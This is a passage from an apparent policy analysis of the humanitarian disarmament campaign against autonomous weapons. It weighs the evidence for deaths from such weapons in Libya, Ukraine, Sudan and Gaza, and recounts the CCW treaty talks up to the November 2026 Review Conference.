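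The main argument that a weapons treaty would have no effect on limits on frontier AI is that different people decide on each. Defence and foreign ministries negotiate over weapons, while economic regulators and legislators deal with companies that sell AI. People who want limits on frontier AI mostly point to what the models can do, which they could see without the campaign. Progress in AI also makes both causes seem more urgent, so they could grow at the same time without either helping the other.

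### How the landmine method spread

Humanitarian campaigning has moved from one weapon to another before. The landmine coalition stayed together after its treaty took effect in 1999, and in 2003 its steering committee and the peace group PAX formed the core of a new coalition against cluster munitions. These are bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives, some of which lie unexploded for years. Human Rights Watch had at first opposed a ban and wanted only a moratorium, but the new coalition soon demanded a complete ban like the one on landmines.

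Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, studied the killer robots campaign and five others by mapping links between organisations' websites, interviewing campaigners and tracing their careers. They found that a small group of specialists moved between organisations and repeatedly became central to new campaigns. Thomas Nash worked for New Zealand's disarmament ambassador during the landmine campaign and later coordinated the cluster munitions coalition. In 2011 he and Richard Moyes, another veteran of that coalition, founded Article 36, which helped to start the killer robots campaign. Mary Wareham assisted Jody Williams on landmines, worked on cluster munitions and small arms for Oxfam, and then coordinated the killer robots campaign from Human Rights Watch.

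Governments also reused the method. In 2007 a group of states tired of vetoes in the CCW began the Oslo Process. According to Wan and colleagues, unlike in the CCW, states committed to a goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting, and included civil society groups. The Convention on Cluster Munitions followed in 2008. It now has 111 members, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined.

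Nuclear weapons were a harder test, because no one had used them in war since 1945 and campaigners had opposed them for decades on other grounds. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons began in 2007 with slogans such as "Peace Not War". In 2010, as work on the cluster munitions treaty wound down, it began presenting nuclear weapons as a humanitarian problem. By 2012 it had a new steering committee that included PAX, Article 36 and Norwegian People's Aid. They collected testimony from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and evidence about radiation. In 2013 Norway hosted the first conference on the weapons' humanitarian effects (Harvard Law School Human Rights Program, 2022).

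In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, though no nuclear power has joined it. The Harvard Gazette's *One win against weapons could fuel another* (2018) reports that Beatrice Fihn, who directed the campaign for the treaty, told a Harvard audience the next year that it might be better to mobilise other states than to wait for the worst ones to lead.

Campaigners naturally believe that one treaty led to the next. Human Rights Watch's *Preventing Suffering through 'Humanitarian Disarmament'* (2017) credits earlier treaties with inspiring the nuclear ban. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Follow-up initiatives and challenges*, an independent teaching text, largely agrees, tracing the ban partly to the Oslo Process and to partnerships between cluster munitions campaigners and officials. The overlap of people between campaigns is well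 documented. It is harder to know whether states signed later treaties because of earlier ones, since a government that cares about civilians might have signed them all anyway. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen also chose six prominent campaigns that were launched, so their study offers little evidence about the ideas that these specialists turned down.

They think the spread happened because specialists look for issues on which they can reuse their skills, contacts and ways of arguing, which does not rely on grafting. Small arms support this, because campaigners presented the trade in rifles much as they had presented landmines, even though a rifle can be aimed at a soldier and is not inherently indiscriminate. The killer robots campaign also fits. The roboticists who first raised the issue favoured regulation, but the specialists wanted a ban on humanitarian grounds. Wareham told the researchers,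 "We don't do arms control."

This account gives reasons for both hope and doubt about limits on frontier AI. Specialists applied their method to weapons as different as landmines and nuclear missiles. But they did so because they were weapons specialists, and it is less clear why they would apply it to a company's data centre. They also won over fewer governments each time the issue got harder. Norway, which had sponsored earlier campaigns, stood aside from the early talks on autonomous weapons. Of the 28 countries that had called for a ban by November 2018, 26 had ties to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, and many of these worried mainly about falling further behind rich countries' armies.

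There is also some evidence that goodwill runs out, at least among campaigners. In 2017 Wareham said that funding was dropping off, and another campaigner, Laura Boillot, said that three weapons campaigns were competing for money and attention. Bosheim, Løvold and Marsh (2024), in *What Can We Learn from Past Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns?*, report growing concern that humanitarian campaigning is losing momentum.

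The humanitarian disarmament movement's record includes no limits on technologies that are not weapons. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) lists treaties on landmines, cluster munitions, nuclear weapons and the arms trade, and a declaration on explosive weapons in towns and cities. This is partly a matter of definition, since Docherty, a lawyer at the clinic, defines humanitarian disarmament as addressing the harm that arms inflict. A movement could still have influence outside its main field. Human rights groups, for example, campaigned to get human rights into the 2015 Paris climate agreement. But the disarmament precedents show only that campaigners can use the same method against different weapons.

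### What to look for

The three views lead to different expectations about what happened after 2013.

| Evidence | Pathway view | Confinement view | No-effect view |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Weapons campaigners and diplomats go on to work for limits on frontier AI | They treat AI as their subject but stay with weapons | Mostly different people work on each |
| States | Those that lead on the weapons treaty later lead on frontier limits | They lead on weapons and rarely raise other AI dangers | Support for one tells you little about support for the other |
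| Legal language | Frontier rules take over terms such as "meaningful human control" | The terms stay in texts about the use of force | Frontier rules borrow from elsewhere, such as product safety law |
| Mandates | Weapons bodies take on wider AI questions, or new AI bodies grow out of them | Weapons bodies refuse wider questions, and governments do not take them elsewhere | New AI bodies arise separately |
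| Exclusion clauses, which take military uses out of a law | Lawmakers narrow or drop them as the two subjects join | Lawmakers justify them by pointing to the weapons talks | They follow from older limits on what an institution may regulate |

Some of this evidence would be ambiguous even if it were found. The Future of Life Institute has worked on both autonomous weapons and AGI, but its interest in long-term AI risk could explain both. Evidence for the pathway view would need to include dates and personal accounts showing that people came to frontier AI through the weapons work. A state's support for both kinds of limits would also be ambiguous, because a government that favors treaties in general may support every proposal.

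Weapons treaties can also borrow language from AI principles. *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, advised the drafters of a weapons treaty to draw on existing non-binding principles on AI. If the same phrase appears in a weapons text and an AI law, knowing which came first helps in judging whether one influenced the other.

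A law that excludes military AI does not by itself support the confinement view, even though it separates weapons from civilian AI. Aguirre's own explanation is that institutions drop military matters to make agreement easier, which would produce the same clause even if the campaign had never existed. The clause would support the confinement view only if the drafting record showed that lawmakers left military AI out because someone else was already dealing with it.

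## How strong is the evidence that autonomous weapons have killed people?

For years the campaign against autonomous weapons could cite only hypothetical victims, such as the mother and children in *Losing Humanity*. Real victims would give governments a concrete harm from AI to respond to, though perhaps not the kind that worries people who want limits on frontier AI.

If landmines count, as they do under the ICRC's definition, autonomous weapons have killed people for generations. The newer worry is a weapon whose software recognises a target through a camera and attacks it without anyone approving the choice. To show that such a weapon killed someone, an investigator needs evidence that it could select targets, that its users had turned that function on, and that a particular person died as a result. In most reported cases, there is evidence only that the weapon could select targets.

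### *Slaughterbots* and the years without victims

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, released *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film set in the near future about palm-sized drones that recognise faces and carry a small explosive charge. A technology executive boasts that a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder members of Congress and student activists. At the end Russell tells viewers that the film only combines and shrinks existing technologies.

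The film screened at the CCW's meeting in Geneva that month and soon passed two million views on YouTube. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought the scenario far-fetched. He wrote that armies were already working on ways to jam and shoot down small drones, and that even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Russell, Aguirre and two colleagues replied that such drones could still become weapons of mass destruction, because one attacker could launch as many as they could buy. In 2018, a Swiss government drone centre tested one element of the story by setting off a three-gram charge against a model head, and concluded that a real victim would be very unlikely to survive.

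Scharre also noticed that the drones in the film kill exactly the people their owners want dead. The campaign's main argument at the time, however, was that machines could not tell one person from another. The film may have made the danger of cheap, accurate murder easier to picture, but neither it nor its 2021 sequel is evidence that anyone had been harmed that way.

### Libya

By the time the sequel came out, journalists had reported an apparent real case. In March 2021 a UN Panel of Experts published a report on the civil war in Libya. One passage described a March 2020 offensive in which troops loyal to the UN-backed government drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The experts wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that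 dives at its target and explodes. Its manufacturer, STM, advertises software that recognises vehicles and people, but an operator can also fly the drone by hand.

The passage, reprinted for law students in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, is weaker evidence than the headlines about it suggested. The word "or" leaves unclear which kind of weapon hit whom. The experts added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", which describes what the weapons could do after losing contact with an operator. They did not write that any weapon had lost contact, or that one had selected and killed a person.

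In the original, a phrase about "significant casualties" comes straight after a mention of Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to refer to them, though some readers also took it to mean his soldiers. That May, Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reported that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, but added that this was unconfirmed and that nobody knew whether any of the soldiers had died.

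Specialists interpreted these paragraphs differently. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher who studies drone warfare, told The Verge that the report "heavily implies" the drones had used machine learning to find their targets. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could work that way but said nobody knew whether it had. He also pointed out that the fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which would make it hard to attribute a particular death to a drone.

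Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, thought the search for a first victim was a distraction. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he argued that lawyers should ask whether the drone could comply with the laws of war. A commander who launches a drone knowing that it cannot spare retreating soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender may in effect be ordering that no one be left alive, which the law forbids. If the commander can keep the drone to places without civilians and it can recognise surrender, Nasu saw no legal need for a person to approve each strike. This is a sensible way to judge a weapon, but it doesn't give campaigners victims to point to, as the landmine campaign had. No identified person's death in Libya can be traced to a machine's selection of a target.

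### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced far more evidence, but most of it concerns drones that steer themselves to a target a human has chosen. Both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many remotely piloted drones lose contact before they reach their targets. Engineers responded with "last-mile" or terminal guidance, in which a pilot marks a vehicle on the camera feed and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the final seconds, even if the radio link fails. One Ukrainian firm, The Fourth Law, sells an add-on guidance module from $150 and claims that it raises hit rates two to five times, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. It maintained that a human decides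 to use the technology.

These drones have presumably killed many people, but since the pilot picks the target, they are not autonomous weapons. A lock might slip from a truck to the car beside it, which would make the distinction less clear, though no published case appears to depend on such an error.

People who write about the war often blur the distinction. The Transformer essay against the "ban or bust" attitude said that autonomous weapons were causing "daily battlefield casualties" in Ukraine, but it cited no case. The claim is plausible if it includes casualties from weapons with terminal guidance, but very hard to support otherwise. Reporters have also made the opposite error. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (mid-November 2026) said that humans still remotely controlled the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. That fairly describes most of them, but by then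 there was evidence of exceptions.

### A drone maker's account of 2024

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a battlefield test two years earlier. He said soldiers had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator Mode". The drones had no link to an operator, sent back no video, and were to attack whatever they found. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and counted "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

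If this is true, people deliberately let software decide whom to attack, and it selected human beings. No other reported case comes as close to what the campaign warned about in 2012. Kokhanovskyy's account covers all three things an investigator would want to know, but he is the only source for it. Nobody watched the attacks, and nobody has named the dead. The reconnaissance pilots saw bodies and a truck afterwards and inferred the cause, but artillery and ordinary drones were also killing people on that stretch of front.

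Kokhanovskyy also makes drones for a living, so he has a reason to say that they work. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which hedges the story with "if true", notes that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors and wants to change Ukraine's rules, which forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. But he was describing something those rules prohibit, at an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, which would be an unlikely place to invent an embarrassing story. The test probably took place, and it may well have killed two soldiers.

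### Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 about six small Russian drones flew into Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Operators had sent them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. One struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, Roman Karpiy, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died of their injuries.

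Seven weeks later, The New York Times published an investigation into the attack, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Citing drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that had examined the wreckage, Kramer reported that the operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where its software was to choose the exact object to hit, most likely the propane tanks.

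The several kinds of evidence they offered are not equally strong. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and none of them was transmitting. This makes a remote pilot very unlikely. But a drone that flies to preset coordinates doesn't need a pilot either, and Russia has used such drones for years.

Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that the modules were genuine. But a drone can use a minicomputer only for navigation, by comparing the ground below with stored images, and the module did contain terrain images for that purpose. Ukrainian intelligence has found the same product in a Russian cruise missile.

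The best evidence that the drone selected its own target is therefore the code. According to Ukrainian officials cited by Kramer, the module had no encryption, so their specialists could read which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. No outside laboratory has published an analysis of the code. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary in a Russian news outlet, notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in Kramer's article. The article's reporters saw and photographed two other drones, which had come down largely intact.

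Ukraine gains from showing that Russia uses frightening weapons on civilians, but its officials have also disclosed Ukraine's own tests of fully autonomous drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, told the Times that these drones had attacked fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, according to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*. He said they had killed no civilians, which leaves open whether they killed soldiers.

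Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian deaths. Zaporizhzhia is the best supported of the reported cases. The victims have been named, and the missing antennas, radio silence, hardware and reported code all suggest that the drone was operating autonomously. An independent examination of the module might still change this assessment.

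It is less clear that a machine's choice killed these people. People in the Russian military chose to attack a petrol station and trained a drone to look for propane tanks, but the drone crashed on the way. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, it failed to get round a building. The software did not select Bubynets, Svirin or Karpiy. The campaign had warned that a machine would mistake a civilian for a soldier, but here the main wrong was the human decision to attack the station.

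Autonomy may still have contributed. An operator watching a video feed might have steered round the building, or seen people sheltering and turned the drone away, but the drone had no link to an operator, so nobody had that chance. The rule of precaution is meant to preserve that chance, and its loss is the strongest reason to count Zaporizhzhia as the kind of harm the campaign predicted. But some experts told Kramer that weapons ought to carry AI because a weapon with AI can at least check for people before it strikes, unlike a shell or an unguided bomb. If Russia had sent a drone to preset coordinates at the same petrol station, three people might have died in much the same way.

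### Sudan

Campaigners and commentators sometimes cite Sudan's civil war, where drones have killed many more civilians. The UN human rights office's *Türk issues high alert on widening Sudan conflict* attributes at least 880 civilian deaths to drone strikes between January and April 2026, more than 80 per cent of the conflict's civilian deaths in that period. The figure does not separate strikes by whether people or software chose the targets.

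What is known about the drones used in Sudan's war suggests that people choose the targets. The drones that Sudan Tribune lists include Turkish and Iranian strike aircraft and commercial quadcopters that fighters have adapted to drop mortar shells. Arab News' *How foreign-backed drones are fueling atrocities in Sudan and prolonging conflict* reports that Nathaniel Raymond, a Yale researcher whose team studies satellite images of the war, said the long-range attack drones of the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces need a ground-control station and a satellite uplink. A control link does not rule out software that picks targets, but an army that wanted only such software would have less need for one.

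Abraham Ename Minko, a policy analyst, however, writes in ACCORD's *AI-Powered Early Warning Systems and the Governance of Autonomous Surveillance Technologies* that AI-enabled swarms have carried out strikes in Sudan "with minimal human oversight". His example is an attack on a hospital in Kalogi that killed more than 114 people, which he attributes to "algorithmic targeting". He names no weapon or witness and offers no technical finding. He then cites Sudan as a precedent for an African ban on autonomous weapons. Without evidence of how the attackers chose the hospital, the attack cannot support a claim that the weapons were autonomous.

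### Gaza and AI that recommends targets

Israel's war in Gaza is a different case because the AI is reportedly used to select targets before a weapon is launched. According to +972 Magazine and the Guardian, systems called Lavender and The Gospel sift intelligence data to generate and rank possible targets. A human then approves a target, and the armed forces attack it with ordinary weapons. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify terrorist operatives and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

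Software can fill a target list much faster than analysts can, and human rights organisations blame this speed for the mistaken killing of civilians, according to Kurir's *SVET STRAHUJE OD NOVOG ORUŽJA KOJE SAMO BIRA METE I UBIJA!*, a Serbian summary of a Guardian report. If the organisations are right, AI recommendations may have contributed to many more deaths than autonomous weapons have.

These would still not be deaths from autonomous weapons, because a person approved each attack, though the public usually can't find out how carefully. A treaty that covered only weapons that select targets by themselves could leave such attacks unrestricted. The article that Kurir summarises moves directly from the Zaporizhzhia deaths to Gaza in its account of the harm autonomous weapons have already done, so a reader could easily conclude that a robot had selected the victims in both places.

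No known public source attributes an identified death in the 2026 war in Iran to a weapon that selected its own target. This is weak evidence that no such death occurred, because one could easily go unnoticed.

### Why proof is hard to get

Autonomy can be a setting on a drone that can also be operated manually. Kallenborn told The Verge that "the Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." A witness on the ground sees a quadcopter dive in either case. The wreckage looks the same too, because a drone with terminal guidance and one that finds its own targets can have the same body, camera and computer.

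Other clues are ambiguous. Radio silence suggests that nobody was flying the drone, but many Russian and Ukrainian pilots now steer through a long fibre-optic cable, which emits no radio signals. A piloted drone also goes quiet if jamming cuts its link in the last seconds of an attack. The drone's computer might show whether a person was in control, but the explosion destroys it if the weapon works as intended.

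Investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky that some of the drones failed to explode and that whoever built the drones had not encrypted the module. Russia can fix both problems. Any treaty that permitted terminal guidance but banned self-selected targets would depend on similar luck, because proof of a violation would often have to come from wreckage after a strike.

Armies know which setting they used, but they have reasons to keep it secret. Disclosing it would show the enemy how a weapon works, and in Ukraine it could mean admitting to a breach of the army's own rules. Kokhanovskyy's test stayed out of the news for two years. Autonomous weapons may therefore have killed more people than anyone outside the armies knows. The secrecy also makes exaggerated claims hard to disprove, and both sides in the treaty debate can interpret the lack of evidence to fit what they already believe.

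### What campaigners claimed in November 2026

On 21 November 2026, the day the Review Conference in Geneva ended, Max Tegmark, the physicist and machine-learning researcher who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians and proliferating to bad actors." He was using the name of a fictional weapon for real ones. His statement, published in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), does not identify any attack.

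A more restrained Associated Press report from the same day, published by WAMC as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have been used in "some select instances" but not widely. The two statements can both be true. Three civilians died in Zaporizhzhia, and if the Ukrainian account is right, an autonomous weapon killed them. But "are killing" suggests that such deaths happen regularly, and the public evidence that autonomous weapons have killed civilians consists of that one attack.

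Cordula Droege, the ICRC's director of international law, was more careful than Tegmark. She said AI was appearing on battlefields and perhaps already in weapon systems, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the Guardian's report. In the Serbian version, she adds that the world is very close to crossing the red lines a treaty should set, above all machines targeting people. That fits the evidence from Zaporizhzhia, where the drone was searching for a tank of gas. But if Kokhanovskyy told the truth, Ukraine crossed that line in 2024.

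Campaigners do not need a large number of victims to make their case. Countries banned blinding lasers before there were any victims, and people should not have to wait for a massacre to object to a weapon. But a government that discovers that a claimed toll rests on a single attack may discount the next warning too. The claim that "an autonomous drone has probably killed three civilians in Ukraine, and nobody can rule out others" would be harder to dispute and still alarming.

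### What these deaths show about AI

Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, described the Zaporizhzhia drone as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Engineers call this kind of software a narrow classifier, which can only sort images into a few categories. Limits on frontier AI would not have covered this software, which ran on a computer that students buy for robotics projects.

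The software also had no aims of its own. Russian officers wanted to hit a petrol station, and somebody trained a machine to help them do it. Ukrainian soldiers near Bakhmut wanted to kill whatever was in front of them and turned on a mode that would do so. In both cases the danger came from what people wanted and from a tool that was cheap and somewhat unreliable. The reported deaths are therefore not evidence for or against the fear of losing control of AI.

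The deaths do bear on how competition affects promises about human control, an issue in both debates. Ukraine's rules required a person to make the final decision on a target, and its defence ministry still said in September 2026 that humans decide. Yet a drone maker describes a test in which no person made that decision, and a former minister acknowledges other such tests. Jamming had made the link to a human operator a military weakness, and experiments in removing it followed within a few years. Someone who expects AI companies to drop their own safeguards under pressure from rivals could reasonably cite this.

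But an official trying to prevent another attack like the one in Zaporizhzhia would look to rules on targeting, tighter control of resold minicomputers, or better air defence. The case gives little reason to ask how AI companies test new general-purpose models.

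## What have the treaty talks produced?

The campaign set out to get a treaty, but more than twelve years after the first talks there is none. The parties to the CCW have produced a list of principles, a set of draft rules without legal force and, in November 2026, an agreement to keep working for two more years. Most governments say they want binding rules, but the convention works by consensus, so a few have been able to block them.

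### From informal meetings to the failure of 2021

The parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They set up the GGE at their Fifth Review Conference in 2016, and it began work in 2017.

In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed urgent negotiations on a treaty to ensure meaningful human control over the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Russia, Israel, Australia, South Korea and the United States said they could not support a new treaty in the CCW or anywhere else, according to the Future of Life Institute. Russia, acting alone, also got the following year's talks cut from ten days to seven.

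The parties endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019. They agreed that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. They also agreed that the talks should not hamper peaceful uses of "intelligent autonomous technologies", so they meant from early on to leave civilian AI alone. None of the principles created a new obligation, and governments that opposed a treaty could accept all of them.

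Campaigners hoped that the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, would open negotiations. Russia and the United States opposed this, and the parties agreed only to ten more days of expert meetings in 2022. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority of using the consensus rule to hold the majority "hostage". Verity Coyle of Amnesty International wanted willing states to start a process outside the convention, as they had for landmines and cluster munitions, according to Amnesty International UK. Fortune (2021) reported that some people thought the failure might be the best opportunity in years, because it gave states a reason to negotiate elsewhere.

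According to Stop Killer Robots' *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* (2022), Russia held up the expert group's session in March 2022, and the diplomats had to meet informally. The group did not adopt its agenda until 25 July, according to its own report (CCW GGE, 2022).

### The votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty then took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. Its resolutions don't bind states, but they show how many governments will publicly support a demand. Each autumn the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, votes on resolutions before the full Assembly does.

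| Year | Votes in favour (First Committee) | What the resolution asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 2025 | 156 | Completion of the CCW experts' text, "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163 | Negotiations on an instrument |

The first three totals come from Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) and later statements by the campaign. The wording of the third resolution comes from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Support hardly changed in four years, but the resolutions became more demanding. In October 2026 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits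 Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*.

Voting for a resolution commits a state to little, and fewer states sign up as the commitment gets more specific. In August 2026 the campaign counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). By September, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the CCW experts' text, and 70 of them were parties to the convention, according to Human Rights Watch. Those 70 were a majority of the 128 parties, but the majority was recent. The count had been just over 40 at the start of the experts' March session and passed 70 within the week, when a group of African states joined, according to WILPF, a women's peace league that belongs to the campaign.

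### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most supporters of a treaty now want what the campaign and the ICRC want, a ban on some autonomous weapons and rules for the rest, which diplomats call the "two-tier approach". Both tiers appear in a draft that the experts worked on in the last year of their mandate, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

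The draft's first tier prohibits weapons that by nature cause unnecessary suffering or are indiscriminate, and weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. It also prohibits using a weapon in an attack if the user cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. States could not make, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply, except the few they need for training and developing countermeasures.

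All other autonomous weapons fall into the second tier, where they need "context-appropriate human judgement and control". For example, the users of a drone that circles over a road looking for tanks should limit the kinds of target it may attack, the area, the time and the number of strikes. They should be able to switch it off in time, or it should disable itself. The drone should not be able to make significant changes to its own mission without a human, for example by learning during the flight.

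Much of the first tier repeats existing law, since a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already unlawful. The rule about anticipating effects is more useful, because it gives military lawyers something to test. Under that rule, an army could not use a drone if it cannot predict where the drone will strike, even if the drone might happen to hit only soldiers. The draft has no ban on weapons that target people, which Stop Killer Robots considers a critical omission. One of its recommended measures comes close by restricting autonomous weapons to "military objects", but the draft says only that states "should" follow it.

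### The text of September 2026

The experts' three-year mandate ended on Friday 4 September 2026. That afternoon the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the group adopted its final report in the early hours of Saturday.

The report contains the first definition of these weapons that all the parties have accepted, though only as a "working characterization". The definition depends on what a system can do. The group considered and rejected proposals based on a system's purpose or main function, as In den Bosch explained in a session, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. A drone like the Kargu-2, which can find its own targets or be flown by hand, would therefore seem to count however its crew used it.

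In den Bosch also explained that, under the definition, officers who send a weapon against a particular enemy formation have chosen the targets themselves. If they give the weapon a category, such as tanks, and it selects which ones to attack, the weapon is autonomous. On that reading, most of Ukraine's terminal-guidance drones fall outside the definition, while the drone that was apparently looking for propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia meets it.

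The experts also agreed that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and other states insisted on cuts, according to Human Rights Watch. The final text no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, or to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also covers only international humanitarian law, while earlier versions covered all international law. Without the references to design and development, the text is less useful to people who want rules that apply to AI before it is used.

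Some governments accepted the text because they thought it changed nothing. Türkiye, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, stated for the record that the elements created no new obligations, that "control and human judgment" did not mean constant direct control, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. It added that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

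The following week the parties met to prepare the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, another automatic transcript, shows how differently they understood what they had just agreed. In den Bosch called the elements "a monumental result". Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced through deletions at the last minute, and warned that "another deliberative mandate" would settle nothing. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep control of its weapons.

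### The Review Conference, 16–21 November 2026

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) went to Geneva with a proposal for formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

The conference stalled before anyone could debate it. Russia wanted observers, who include the European Union and civil society groups, to speak only at the end of each day and only in a "non-politicised manner". If any state complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole observer segment would have to stop. According to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons* (2026), the main target was the EU, which had often used its time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United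 States also objected. Reaching Critical Will reports in *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024) that Russia used the same tactic at the 2024 annual meeting.

On Monday 16 November the parties therefore could not adopt an agenda, and for much of the week they talked informally behind closed doors. That excluded the organisations that had originally put the subject up for discussion. More than 95 countries still spoke in favour of a treaty during the conference, according to the campaign's count, reported in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

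*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened to the mandate. Magnus Løvold openly favours a treaty in his newsletter, but he followed the drafts closely, and news agencies confirm the outline of his account. At the start of the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The plan then changed as follows.

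| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | Square brackets, which mark disputed text, around the key parts; "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
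| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold reports that Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and that its head of delegation said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. During a break on Friday evening, a crowd of delegates stood around Russia's representative, according to *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, an AFP report reposted by Head Topics. The meeting ended after four in the morning.

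Under the final agreement, the GGE will work through 2027 and 2028 on an instrument about how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. It must decide by consensus.

Losing the word "negotiate" may matter less than the long fight over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted one in 2024. But that committee knew it was writing a convention, whereas an "instrument" could be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" did more damage, because those words expressed the two-tier approach, and the experts will now have to argue for it again.

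### A significant achievement or a lost opportunity?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. She said the path to one was "still open", according to Anews. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a "significant step forward" in a government release (reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

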